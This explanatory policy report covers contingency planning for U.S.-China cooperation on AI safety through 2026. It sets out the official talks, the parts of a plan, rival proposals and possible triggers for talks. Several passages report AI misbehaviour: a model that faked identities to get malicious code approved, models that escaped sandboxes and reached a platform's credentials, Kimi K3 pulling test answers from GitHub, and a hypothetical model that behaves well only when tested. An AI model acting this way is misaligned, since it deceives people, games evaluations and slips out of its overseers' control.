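# Contingency planning for U.S.-China cooperation on AI safety when relations are hostile

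## Background: the rivalry, the official talks since 2023, and the terms

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence, and their governments treat each other as rivals in the field. Through contingency planning for cooperation on AI safety, each government can prepare in advance so that officials could start talks within hours or days if a serious accident or a political opening called for them. Such planning assumes that relations are bad, so it does not require the two sides to trust each other or to settle their disputes over trade, technology and Taiwan first.

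As of early December 2026, relations between the two countries' leaders are warmer than they were a year or two ago, but relations below that level are still poor. The two governments have opened a dialogue on AI and agreed to create an incident channel, an official line through which one side could warn the other of a serious AI incident. But an earlier AI dialogue lapsed after a single meeting in 2024, and most of the disputes surrounding it remain.

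### Terms

AI safety covers efforts to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. One part of it, AI assurance, means producing evidence through testing, evaluation and monitoring that a system behaves as intended and is safe enough for its use. For example, a company might probe a new model before release for behavior its engineers did not want. In a British security test that came to light in August 2026, an Anthropic model created fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code, according to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

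AI security means protecting AI systems from theft, tampering and misuse, and protecting others from attacks carried out with them. Examples include stopping a foreign intelligence service from copying a model and stopping criminals from using one to break into a hospital's network. In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing reads both as placing AI safety and security inside a national security framework. Chinese has a single word, *anquan*, for safety and security, so an English translation of a Chinese statement can suggest a narrower subject than the officials who wrote it intended.

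A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic build such models in the United States, and DeepSeek and Z.ai are among the developers in China. Tsinghua CISS notes that the leaders of both Chinese companies have begun to talk publicly about safety evaluation and responsible deployment.

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In Track 1 talks, officials speak for their governments, as when Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI in New York in September 2026. Track 1.5 talks mix officials with outside experts. The Chinese Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, an American nonprofit, hosted a Track 1.5 meeting of about 40 people in Beijing on 25 August 2026. The agenda covered AI, trade, healthcare and food security, according to Xinhua's *China,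 U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026). The Chinese participants included government personnel, but Xinhua mentioned only people from strategic and business circles on the American side.

Track 2 talks involve only experts from outside government. An established example is the dialogue between Brookings, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's center, which looks for areas where the two governments could usefully engage on AI in national security. Participants can take up technical questions that officials are not ready to discuss. For example, Xiao and Zhu, in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, suggest a scheme for ranking weapons systems by degree of autonomy, which experts could fill in from open sources.

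### Why relations are hostile

The dispute closest to AI is over chips. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the advanced processors that companies use to train and run large models. In a television interview on 20 November 2026, Bessent said the best chip Chinese buyers could purchase, under license, was Nvidia's second-tier H200. He added that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to build their own (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In July, Asia Times described a consensus among Chinese commentators that more curbs would only push Chinese firms toward self-sufficiency.

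Cyberattacks are a second grievance, which AI has made worse. In the same interview, Bessent said "dangerous" Chinese AI models were being used in cyberattacks and argued that the best defense was for American laboratories to keep their lead. That argument makes a shared security problem a reason to compete harder. A spying scandal involving Nvidia increased tensions in November, although Bessent said it did not come up when the two presidents met that month.

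The dispute most likely to end in war is over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. At the May 2026 summit in Beijing, President Xi Jinping warned that mishandling the issue could lead to conflict between the two countries. The White House fact sheet on the summit did not mention Taiwan, which Commersant took as a sign that significant differences remained.

Many people in both capitals believe that leadership in AI will decide national power, and this belief underlies the countries' separate disputes. President Trump has said that the main thing that matters in the AI race is beating China (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Asia Times found Chinese state media and commentators arguing that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

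This belief affects how each side hears warnings about AI safety. When prominent figures in the American industry called in September 2026 for tighter regulation of frontier AI, Trump dismissed existential fears about the technology as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. Chinese leaders and state-backed media attacked the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "fearmongering" meant to give the United States an advantage. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* records both reactions and adds that the rhetoric cooled before the Washington summit later that month. Still, each government had treated much the same safety argument as a trick to favor the other, and anyone who drafts a proposal for cooperation has to expect that response.

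### The official talks, 2023 to September 2026

Official contact on AI began on 15 November 2023, when President Joe Biden and Xi met at the Filoli estate near San Francisco and agreed to set up a dialogue between their governments. Brookings compared the two sides' readouts, the summaries that governments publish after a meeting, and they already differed. The White House reported that the leaders had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI and to improve AI safety through government talks. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, was more cautious and referred only to establishing a dialogue.

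The United States and China held one meeting of their intergovernmental dialogue on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Chinese account, in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), describes an "in-depth, professional and constructive" exchange on risks, global governance and ways to promote AI's social and economic development. According to a commentary in Project Syndicate, Chinese officials also stressed the role of the United Nations and objected to American export controls. The White House reported that its delegation had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. Neither government announced a second meeting. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) cite the way the Geneva talks stalled as a reason for each delegation to pair senior officials with technical experts.

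One result followed in November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This statement of principle came two months before Biden left office and included no procedure for putting it into practice. It remains the clearest joint position the two governments have taken on any danger from AI.

After the Geneva meeting, the two governments held no formal discussion of AI risks until 2026, a gap of about two years in which AI models improved greatly. The dialogue could lapse without either side breaking it off, because it had no publicly known schedule and a new administration took office in Washington without taking it up.

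Trump and Xi revived the idea at their summit in Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that they had agreed to hold talks between the two governments on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent also counted the coming AI talks among the summit's main achievements. But the two governments presented the summit as a whole very differently. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) has "Historic Deals" in its title and opens with benefits for businesses and consumers. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, a China scholar at the Council on Foreign Relations, closely compared the two governments' accounts and concluded that Washington was advertising deals and Beijing a doctrine, and that they meant different things by the "strategic stability" both claimed. Liu called the result a mutually useful ambiguity. That ambiguity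 helps the governments hold a summit, but it is less useful to two officials who need to agree, during an emergency, on what they have promised each other.

The first AI talks under Trump took place in New York on 20 September, four months after the summit, as part of a round of trade negotiations. He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Bessent the American, with U.S. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also present. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in its headline but covers it only in the closing sentence, after several on trade. Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry described the talks as the two sides' first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They did not continue the earlier "first" dialogue in Geneva, which was held under a different U.S.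 president and with different officials. Because AI is now part of the trade talks, a dispute over tariffs could interrupt the AI dialogue.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Both governments published the results within a day of its end, and their texts on AI nearly match. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both texts. Each includes a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, a further exchange in the autumn, and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. Some of the small differences between the texts matter.

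The White House calls the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Super Intelligence is the Trump administration's name for all AI. According to Berkowitz, the White House also said that the two sides had agreed to use the new term. In the passage it published, China's State Council calls the same forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and the incidents "AI incidents". The difference is harmless as long as everyone knows that the terms mean the same thing, but it could cause confusion in a hurried message about a particular system, since many engineers use "superintelligence" for something far beyond current models.

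The two texts also differ on when the next exchange was to occur. The American text has "by November 2026" and the Chinese text "in November 2026", so a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American text. The White House wrote that the two countries had "established" the dialogue, while the State Council wrote that they had agreed to establish it. Neither passage defines an incident, and Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

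Outside AI, the summit brought a two-month extension of the trade truce and, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, an agreement to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs. It quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contact as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". The AI dialogue should be judged by the same standard because, up to then, every step forward had come from a meeting of presidents, and the one attempt at regular work between such meetings had failed.

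### From the Washington summit to December 2026

Chinese officials spoke warmly of the new dialogue in the weeks that followed. On 28 September a reporter asked Guo whether it would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Guo answered that China was willing to keep up exchanges with the United States but wanted the UN to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). On 23 October China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, went further and called for the two countries to discuss "globally-applicable rules and standards" together, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). The White House text is less ambitious and describes the dialogue as a way to exchange views.

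The fullest public description of the November session's purpose came in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side had told Yuyuan Tantian that time was very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specifics in November. The post suggested that they could first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control over a model, and then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what consequences a government would face for failing to report. It also called for AI governance to have a place in the wider exchanges between the two countries, with more voices from other countries. This is a demanding agenda for one session, and there is no sign that Washington had accepted it.

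On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the U.S.-China AI dialogue would hold its first session and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning gave no date and suggested asking the responsible Chinese department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

On 10 November, two members of Trump's cabinet described the state of the talks in rather different tones. At a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York, Bessent said the administration had begun a new round of dialogue with China on AI at Trump's direction. The dialogue aimed to protect both countries from the technology's risks and prevent misunderstandings, and the two governments were building a direct channel for prompt warnings, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). The agenda would include how to assess advanced models before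 deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Assessing models before deployment is effectively AI assurance.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio was more reserved. Asked after a G7 meeting whether the two countries had held serious discussions on AI safeguards, he said that they had talked at a technical level and heard each other's perspectives, but that there was nothing to announce. "That's still a work in progress," he said, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). The two statements are compatible, and together they suggest that a process had started but had not yet produced anything.

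Six days later, on 16 November, the Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips again, this time including chips in data centers outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Three days after that, Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi had greeted Trump at the airport, which he had done for no other foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The chip dispute remained unresolved. These events are a modestly encouraging sign for the dialogue, since new restrictions in the same week did not stop the leaders from meeting or from discussing AI. But they are weak evidence about what would happen in a worse week, when the two presidents were not both trying to show that relations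 were good.

Trump and Xi differed publicly on AI. In Shenzhen, Trump argued that AI rules might hold back innovation, while Xi wanted humans to keep control of the technology, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

The only new understanding from Shenzhen concerns weapons, and the evidence for it is Bessent's account. In an interview on 20 November, he said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the other two might not. No public Chinese text confirms any of the three, although the principle fits what Xi and Wang have said about human control. *Trump and Xi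 agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The understanding appears to cover much more than the 2024 nuclear statement, but it is a weaker commitment because both leaders endorsed a single principle in 2024, whereas this time the U.S. Treasury secretary has described a conversation.

As of 5 December 2026, no public record shows whether the dialogue session due in November took place, was postponed or was cancelled. On 17 November the talks were still to come, and public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The caption above a 24 November opinion column, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still gave November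 as the date of the next dialogue. The officials may have met quietly, at the technical level that Rubio described, or the session may have been delayed. Neither government has publicly announced that the channel is operating, so a planner in either capital would be wise to assume for now that it is not.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting of the year. Rubio expected AI to come up there. Trade will also take up the leaders' time, because they have yet to complete the tariff cuts they promised each other and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

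## What planning for cooperation with a rival means

Governments write plans for events they hope to avoid, such as a pandemic or an attack on an ally. A contingency plan for cooperation is similar, except that the event would lead a government into talks or joint action with an opponent. Neither the AI dialogue nor the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 is a complete plan of this kind.

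### The parts of a plan

Officials could write a complete plan in one sentence, stating the condition that triggers it, the prepared response, who carries it out, and the rule for ending it.

Suppose American investigators find an AI agent breaking into hospital networks in several countries, including China, and cannot tell who is running it. In a plan written beforehand, that finding is the condition that triggers the response. The response is a short technical notice, which lawyers and intelligence officials cleared months earlier, and an offer of a call between specialists the same day. The owner is an office that can send the notice without convening the cabinet. The exchange ends when both countries have closed the security hole, or after 30 days unless the owner renews it.

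Officials must be able to recognize the condition when it occurs. In September 2026 the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the U.S. government to work with China to define the "genuine security threat" from frontier AI that would lead both countries to slow development. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, also pairs a condition with a response, proposing a pact of shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. If the two governments agree only on a phrase such as "serious incident", they put off arguing about its meaning until an incident has happened.

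The choice of owner matters because agencies have to carry out what a president approves. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes some past failures to fragmented bureaucracies, and notes how many agency leaders the United States replaces every four years. Without agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds, reconcile economic and security interests, and authorize the next step, leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process". A permanent office is therefore a safer owner than a trusted adviser who will leave with the president.

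Planners can easily forget to set a rule for ending cooperation. Such a rule reassures skeptics at home that a single exchange will not grow into an open-ended commitment, and it gives officials a basis for stopping if the other side abuses the contact. For example, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that the United States should walk away if Chinese officials want only to trade promises on safety for looser controls on chips. A rule for ending might also have kept the 2024 Geneva dialogue from lapsing by default, since someone would have had to decide whether to end or renew it.

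### How it differs from negotiation, engagement, confidence-building and war planning

A government can write a contingency plan alone and ask its rival for nothing, unlike in a negotiation, where each side gives something up in return for something from the other. The plan may contain an opening offer, but bargaining starts only after the condition it was written for has occurred.

Standing engagement means meeting on a schedule, regardless of current events. Scott Singer, also of Carnegie, argued for it in the week of the May 2026 summit in Beijing. Singer (2026) wrote that there would never be a good time for U.S.-China diplomacy on AI, but that 2026 was much better than 2024 and the two sides should begin. Contingency planning therefore carries a risk that officials with a plan to talk later will treat it as a reason not to talk now.

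A confidence-building measure takes effect as soon as the parties adopt it. For example, if one military announces an exercise in advance, the other is less likely to mistake it for an attack. A contingency plan may go unused for years. One arrangement can include both. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue in which officials would develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents and routinely exchange information, which would build confidence from the start. The officials would also set up procedures for notifying each other of incidents, but would use them, and consult afterwards, only if an incident occurred.

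Planning for cooperation with a rival most closely resembles planning for war. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) concerns a single national project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It recommends crisis plans about as detailed as the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the general U.S. plan for nuclear war from 1961 to 2003. The crises it covers include a threat of attack by a nuclear-armed adversary that fears the project is about to succeed, and compelling evidence that China will reach AGI first.

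People who plan for cooperation can borrow habits from war planners, who work through specific scenarios and draft orders in advance. But a general staff can finish a war plan without the enemy's help and has good reason to hide it. A plan for cooperation works only if someone in the other government answers, understands the message and has authority to act on it. Both sides therefore need to know part of the plan beforehand, at least the vocabulary and whom to call.

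### Three borderline cases

A contingency plan can include a draft agreement that the rival never sees. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, for example, pairs a condition with a response. It recommends that, if the United States has paused its own work, the government tell China about the pause, ideally provide verifiable evidence of the capabilities that caused concern, and begin efforts toward a non-proliferation treaty. A division of the project responsible for scenario planning would keep the plan up to date. A planner would still have to decide how long the pause should last if Beijing did not reply.

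If the United States kept its draft secret, Chinese officials would first read the American terms during an emergency. Differences in terminology would make a misreading more likely. For example, *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". The United States could reduce this risk by agreeing on vocabulary with China while keeping the draft private.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has the opposite weakness. It is a published draft that officials in both capitals can already study, but no government has adopted it, so no one is responsible for carrying it out. The draft includes a staged path for the two countries. They would start by monitoring AI developments, sharing information, and opening secure channels between senior officials. They would then make confidential annual disclosures about high-consequence systems,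 leaving out algorithms and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Later, they would give advance notice of training runs above an agreed size and test ways to check how the other side uses its chips, before reaching a formal agreement.

An unofficial dialogue between researchers can supply parts of a plan, but it is not itself a plan. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has run since 2019, including years when relations were very bad, and has led to three reports on AI terminology, according to Tsinghua CISS. Officials would need such agreed terms in a hurried exchange. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* contrasts resilient research ties with the collapse of policy-level cooperation, and looks for ways to turn research into policy. Participants in an unofficial dialogue cannot commit their governments, and they usually schedule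 their meetings in advance. They would come much closer to a plan if they agreed to convene within a day of a specified event and to pass their findings to a particular office on each side.

Even an installed hotline, which looks like the strongest candidate, is just equipment for delivering a response. Someone still has to decide which events justify a call, who may place it, what the caller may disclose and who must answer. Public accounts of the incident channel announced in September leave most of these questions open, so by this definition the channel is only one component of a plan. A hotline also cannot by itself create the habit of talking that Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) call for in the title of *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*.

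### RAND's argument for keeping the option open

*Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security*, published in May 2026 by RAND, an American policy research organization, is the paper most directly on this subject. According to its abstract, reproduced on the public discussion site Society Speaks, the paper starts from the premise that keeping strategic options open for future engagement with China serves U.S. interests. It proposes five potential lines of effort for doing so, which the abstract does not list.

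Strategic optionality means keeping a course of action available without committing to take it. It most closely resembles a financial option, whose holder pays a small sum now for the right to buy something later at a set price, and may never use that right. Such options are most valuable when the future is hard to predict, as it is with AI.

A person can support planning for cooperation while believing that China is hostile, that its current offers are insincere, and that the United States should stay ahead in AI. The case for planning requires only some chance that talks will one day be useful and some advantage in being ready for them. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) similarly warns that ideas that now seem infeasible or unnecessary may later look urgent and obvious.

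RAND researchers had gone further in an earlier paper. According to RAND's August 2025 newsletter, they expected that at least some cooperation would help both countries avoid bad outcomes in the race to AGI. They did not think cooperation would happen by itself, and they wanted diplomats to start laying a foundation immediately. The premise of the 2026 paper is easier to defend in a hostile Washington because it does not depend on Beijing's willingness to take part.

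The argument for optionality has weaknesses too. An option to cooperate loses value if nobody maintains it, because contacts change jobs and a test written for one generation of models may be useless for the next. The argument also rests only on American interests. Chinese state media have already dismissed American warnings about AI as a bid for advantage, and they could say the same of a plan that Washington justified by its own interests. The most important weakness is that the argument doesn't settle what kind of cooperation to prepare for, and experts disagree about that.

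### Five views of what to prepare

The proposals differ mainly in how much they require from Beijing at the start. Those that require more are generally less likely to survive a bad year in U.S.-China relations. A government could prepare for several at once, but each requires different staff and documents.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has the most ambitious aim. MacCarthy and Schonander report that he wants the two countries to reach safety agreements that would probably hold back Chinese AI to some extent and American AI a little. He also favors tighter export controls, which he thinks are compatible with cooperation on safety and wants to keep out of the safety talks. A Chinese negotiator would notice that this approach limits both countries' models while the United States keeps restricting China's chips.

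Whether either government would accept limits depends partly on what it expects the other to do. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. According to the Center for American Progress, Bessent said on 8 September that the United States could not pause because the Chinese would not. That objection to pausing alone is compatible with the paper's argument for mutual restraint.

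An example with invented numbers shows why. Each country scores 4 if both hold back, 2 if both race, 3 if it races while the other holds back, and 0 if it holds back alone. Mutual restraint is the best result for both. But a government that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p can expect 4p from restraint and p + 2 from racing, so restraint is the better choice only when p is above two-thirds. With these scores, Bessent's doubts about China are enough to favor racing, even for someone who accepts that mutual restraint would be best. If racing alone scored 5 instead of 3, a country would do better by racing whatever it expected its rival to do, and only enforceable penalties could change that.

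An agreement like McGuire's would therefore need a way to check the other side's compliance without relying on goodwill. Officials would also need, on the first day, a draft text with thresholds for the models it covered and the legal power to make their own companies comply. No government could prepare all of this in a week.

Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, does not expect arms control but thinks the dialogue could produce a crisis-management mechanism. As MacCarthy and Schonander describe it, the two governments would define red lines, or acts that neither would tolerate, in fields that include AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, the theft of models, and the use of AI by third parties and nonstate groups. Third-party and nonstate use is probably the easiest of these to address, since neither government has to accuse the other. Hass and Chan report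 in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI* that, before the May summit, Treasury officials had signaled an interest in cooperating against "threats from nonstate actors".

On the first day, this mechanism would need a working line with trained staff at both ends, an agreed list of events that justify using it, and draft messages. It would also need someone with access to intelligence who could say quickly whether their own government was behind an incident. Godek and Elmgren base their proposal on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea and in the air. They conclude from precedent that such dialogues can last if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in taking part. A crisis mechanism may therefore depend on extensive routine contact beforehand.

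MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings in July 2026, thought Triolo's aim was too much to hope for in the next phase. They wanted technical experts in the two governments to exchange information regularly, without concessions or mutual limits. The experts would discuss AI help with cyberattacks, AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and reliability failures that could cripple critical infrastructure. The governments could agree on red lines later, once the exchange had restored a minimum of trust.

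Their model is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. They think each country already intended, for its own reasons, to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons, and that the diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. This approach works well where interests already match, but it helps less in a crisis, when each side may want the other to do something it would not otherwise do.

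The disagreement with Triolo is now partly out of date. Two months after the Brookings article, both governments agreed to create an incident channel, which is one piece of a crisis mechanism, though they have published no red lines. The October post linked to China's state broadcaster went well beyond an exchange of practices by bringing up consequences for a government that failed to report an incident. The closest thing to a contingency plan in MacCarthy and Schonander's scheme is their suggestion that the parties might commit to contacting each other between meetings when something urgent happens.

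The Brookings approach needs relatively little on the first day. Each government would bring a suitable delegation and a file of testing methods it had already cleared for sharing. At the 2024 talks in Geneva, the United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

Sheehan calls Carnegie's version "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks from its own systems, whatever the other did, because it considered this essential to its own security. The most important decisions would be domestic. Contact between the two countries would be meant to make both countries' systems safer and to show each side what precautions the other takes. Sheehan expects leaders who know nothing about a rival's testing to assume that the rival has sacrificed safety for speed.

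Brookings borrows the word "parallel" from Sheehan, and the two proposals overlap heavily. Sheehan also explains how talks can be useful without trust. An American official cannot simply believe a Chinese counterpart who claims to take a danger seriously, but over several hours of detailed discussion, the official can usually tell whether the other side has thought hard about it. This seems right, but the official learns much less about what the other side intends to do, since a government that understood a danger perfectly could still decide to run the risk.

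Sheehan also expects each country to learn from the other. American researchers have been testing frontier models for dangerous abilities for longer, while Chinese regulators have spent four years running mandatory registration and testing. Cooperation therefore requires, from the first day, a domestic safety program substantial enough to be worth describing and specialists who can judge the other side's answers. Binding agreements would be a bonus. Sheehan admits that this approach may not be enough and that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly. To do so, they would need something already drafted.

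The United States could carry out the fifth proposal without China's cooperation. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND paper, warns of serious danger in an all-out race driven by the belief that the first country to build AGI will gain a lasting and overwhelming advantage. Its strategy draws on developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry, when "riding out" an attack meant absorbing it and still being able to respond. The United States would make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or restrict the pace of progress.

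Like RAND's contingency paper, Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy aims to keep as many long-term options open as possible. It is not a plan for cooperation, but it does not rule cooperation out. A RAND essay by Michael Mazarr, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. The two halves of the Rideout strategy are in some tension, however. Backup systems threaten nobody, but Chinese planners could see new means of countering their forces as preparation for an attack.

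Resilience also helps a country compete. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, finds that even modest advantages in resilience could compound into decisive ones, and describes steps for individuals, firms, infrastructure operators and every level of government. Those steps have to be complete before an emergency begins, because nobody can build spare capacity during one. For example, a hospital that has practiced working from paper records can keep treating patients after a cyberattack even if officials in Beijing don't answer calls.

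## Events and conditions that could open talks

A trigger is an event or finding, named in advance, that activates a plan. A window is a limited period in which both leaderships are politically able to talk. Interests align when both governments would do better by taking some joint step than by acting alone, whatever they think of each other. People who predict that an AI crisis will bring Washington and Beijing together usually assume that this trigger will come with a window and aligned interests.

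Climate policy shows that two countries can have a shared reason to talk but no political opportunity to do so. In August 2022 Beijing suspended its climate talks with Washington after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, though neither country's interest in a stable climate had changed. Talks became possible again in November, when Biden and Xi met in Bali. In 2026 the presidents' summits created an opportunity for AI talks without any emergency to force them.

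Officials can specify in advance which events should trigger talks, and they can choose those events by working out which dangers threaten both countries. They cannot schedule the periods when conditions favor talks, but they can prepare for them.

### Five candidate triggers

If an AI system acted outside its developer's control, the developer would usually be the first to know because it holds the logs, but it might still find out late. *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (衡宇, 2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed such an incident in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own cybersecurity tests and discovered that its models had reached real organizations' systems. With good logs, a developer can be nearly certain what its system did, though much less certain why. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, has no logs of other people's copies,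 so a victim or an outside tester would probably notice first.

The victims of an AI-enabled attack by a criminal or terrorist group might notice the damage within hours, but finding out who did it, and whether AI helped, could take weeks. Investigators can no longer treat a sophisticated cyberattack as a sign that a government was behind it. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with human operators and found that people with little experience can now carry out offensive operations using agents. A biological attack would take longer to recognize, because doctors would see the first unusual cases days or weeks after the release. The symptoms would not show whether an AI model had helped design the pathogen. A plan's condition for opening talks should therefore describe the damage and the lack of evidence for a state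 sponsor, and leave open whether AI played a part.

If a company's models suddenly became much more capable, the company would know almost at once, its own government might learn soon afterwards, and the rival government would find out last. American estimates of Chinese progress show how rough a rival's knowledge can be. According to CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, most assessments are that China already has models that match the new American ones in cyber operations or will have them in slightly less than a year. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that AGI's emergence may be neither discrete nor observable (CNAS 2026), so policymakers may be unable to divide the race into phases, such as one state being on the cusp of AGI and then possessing it. A sudden jump is also the trigger for talks most likely to backfire, since the leading country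 has little reason to announce it and the other has strong reasons to catch up, steal or sabotage.

A developer may never notice that its model weights were stolen, because copying a file leaves the original in place. If it does notice, its security team may confirm within days that the data was taken but still not know who has it. If the evidence points to Chinese intelligence, raising the theft with Beijing would amount to an accusation, and cooperation would be impossible. Theft could open talks only if a criminal group or a third country held the copy and might use it against both the United States and China. A planner could make this a condition for talks, but investigators could rarely confirm it in time.

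Researchers would reach a scientific finding of danger first, perhaps months before officials paid attention to it. For example, a laboratory might show that a training method common in both countries produced models that behaved well only when they detected a test. Other laboratories in both countries could repeat the experiment, so the two governments could eventually be more certain of this finding than of any other trigger, and nobody would be accused of wrongdoing. But the finding would set no deadline, so ministers could easily postpone dealing with it.

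None of these triggers is both quick and certain. Officials who wait for certainty will usually start too late, so the plan has to begin with a step they would not regret if their early guess about the cause proved wrong.

### Two incidents from the summer of 2026

Officials can test a threshold for opening talks against real cases. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), published on the eve of the September summit, listed incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had acted beyond what their testers intended. 衡宇's article adds Meta to the list. If every such incident had triggered talks, officials would have had incidents from at least five developers to discuss in about three months, and neither side would have treated the next alert as urgent.

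A stricter threshold might require that the AI system has acted on other people's systems without permission, that the effects could reach the other country, and that a warning would let the other government do something useful.

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated environment and entered parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. 衡宇 reports that they reached internal data and service credentials. Chinese companies also publish models on Hugging Face, so its security affects them, and an early warning would have let them check their accounts and files. This incident arguably meets all three parts, though barely. It would have justified a short technical notice to Beijing within a day or so, but not a call between ministers, because neither account describes harm to people or critical infrastructure.

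The Moonshot incident sounded just as alarming but was much less serious. On 7 August the American firm Frontier Security reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got around the limits of a cybersecurity test. According to 每日经济新闻's *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026), the test environment blocked most of the internet but left open GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that software could update. Kimi K3 found the opening and downloaded the answers to the test, but it attacked nobody. Frontier Security criticised the testing tools it had used, which came from Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute rejected the criticism and blamed the firm's setup. Frontier Security replied that it had used the default settings. Moonshot declined to comment.

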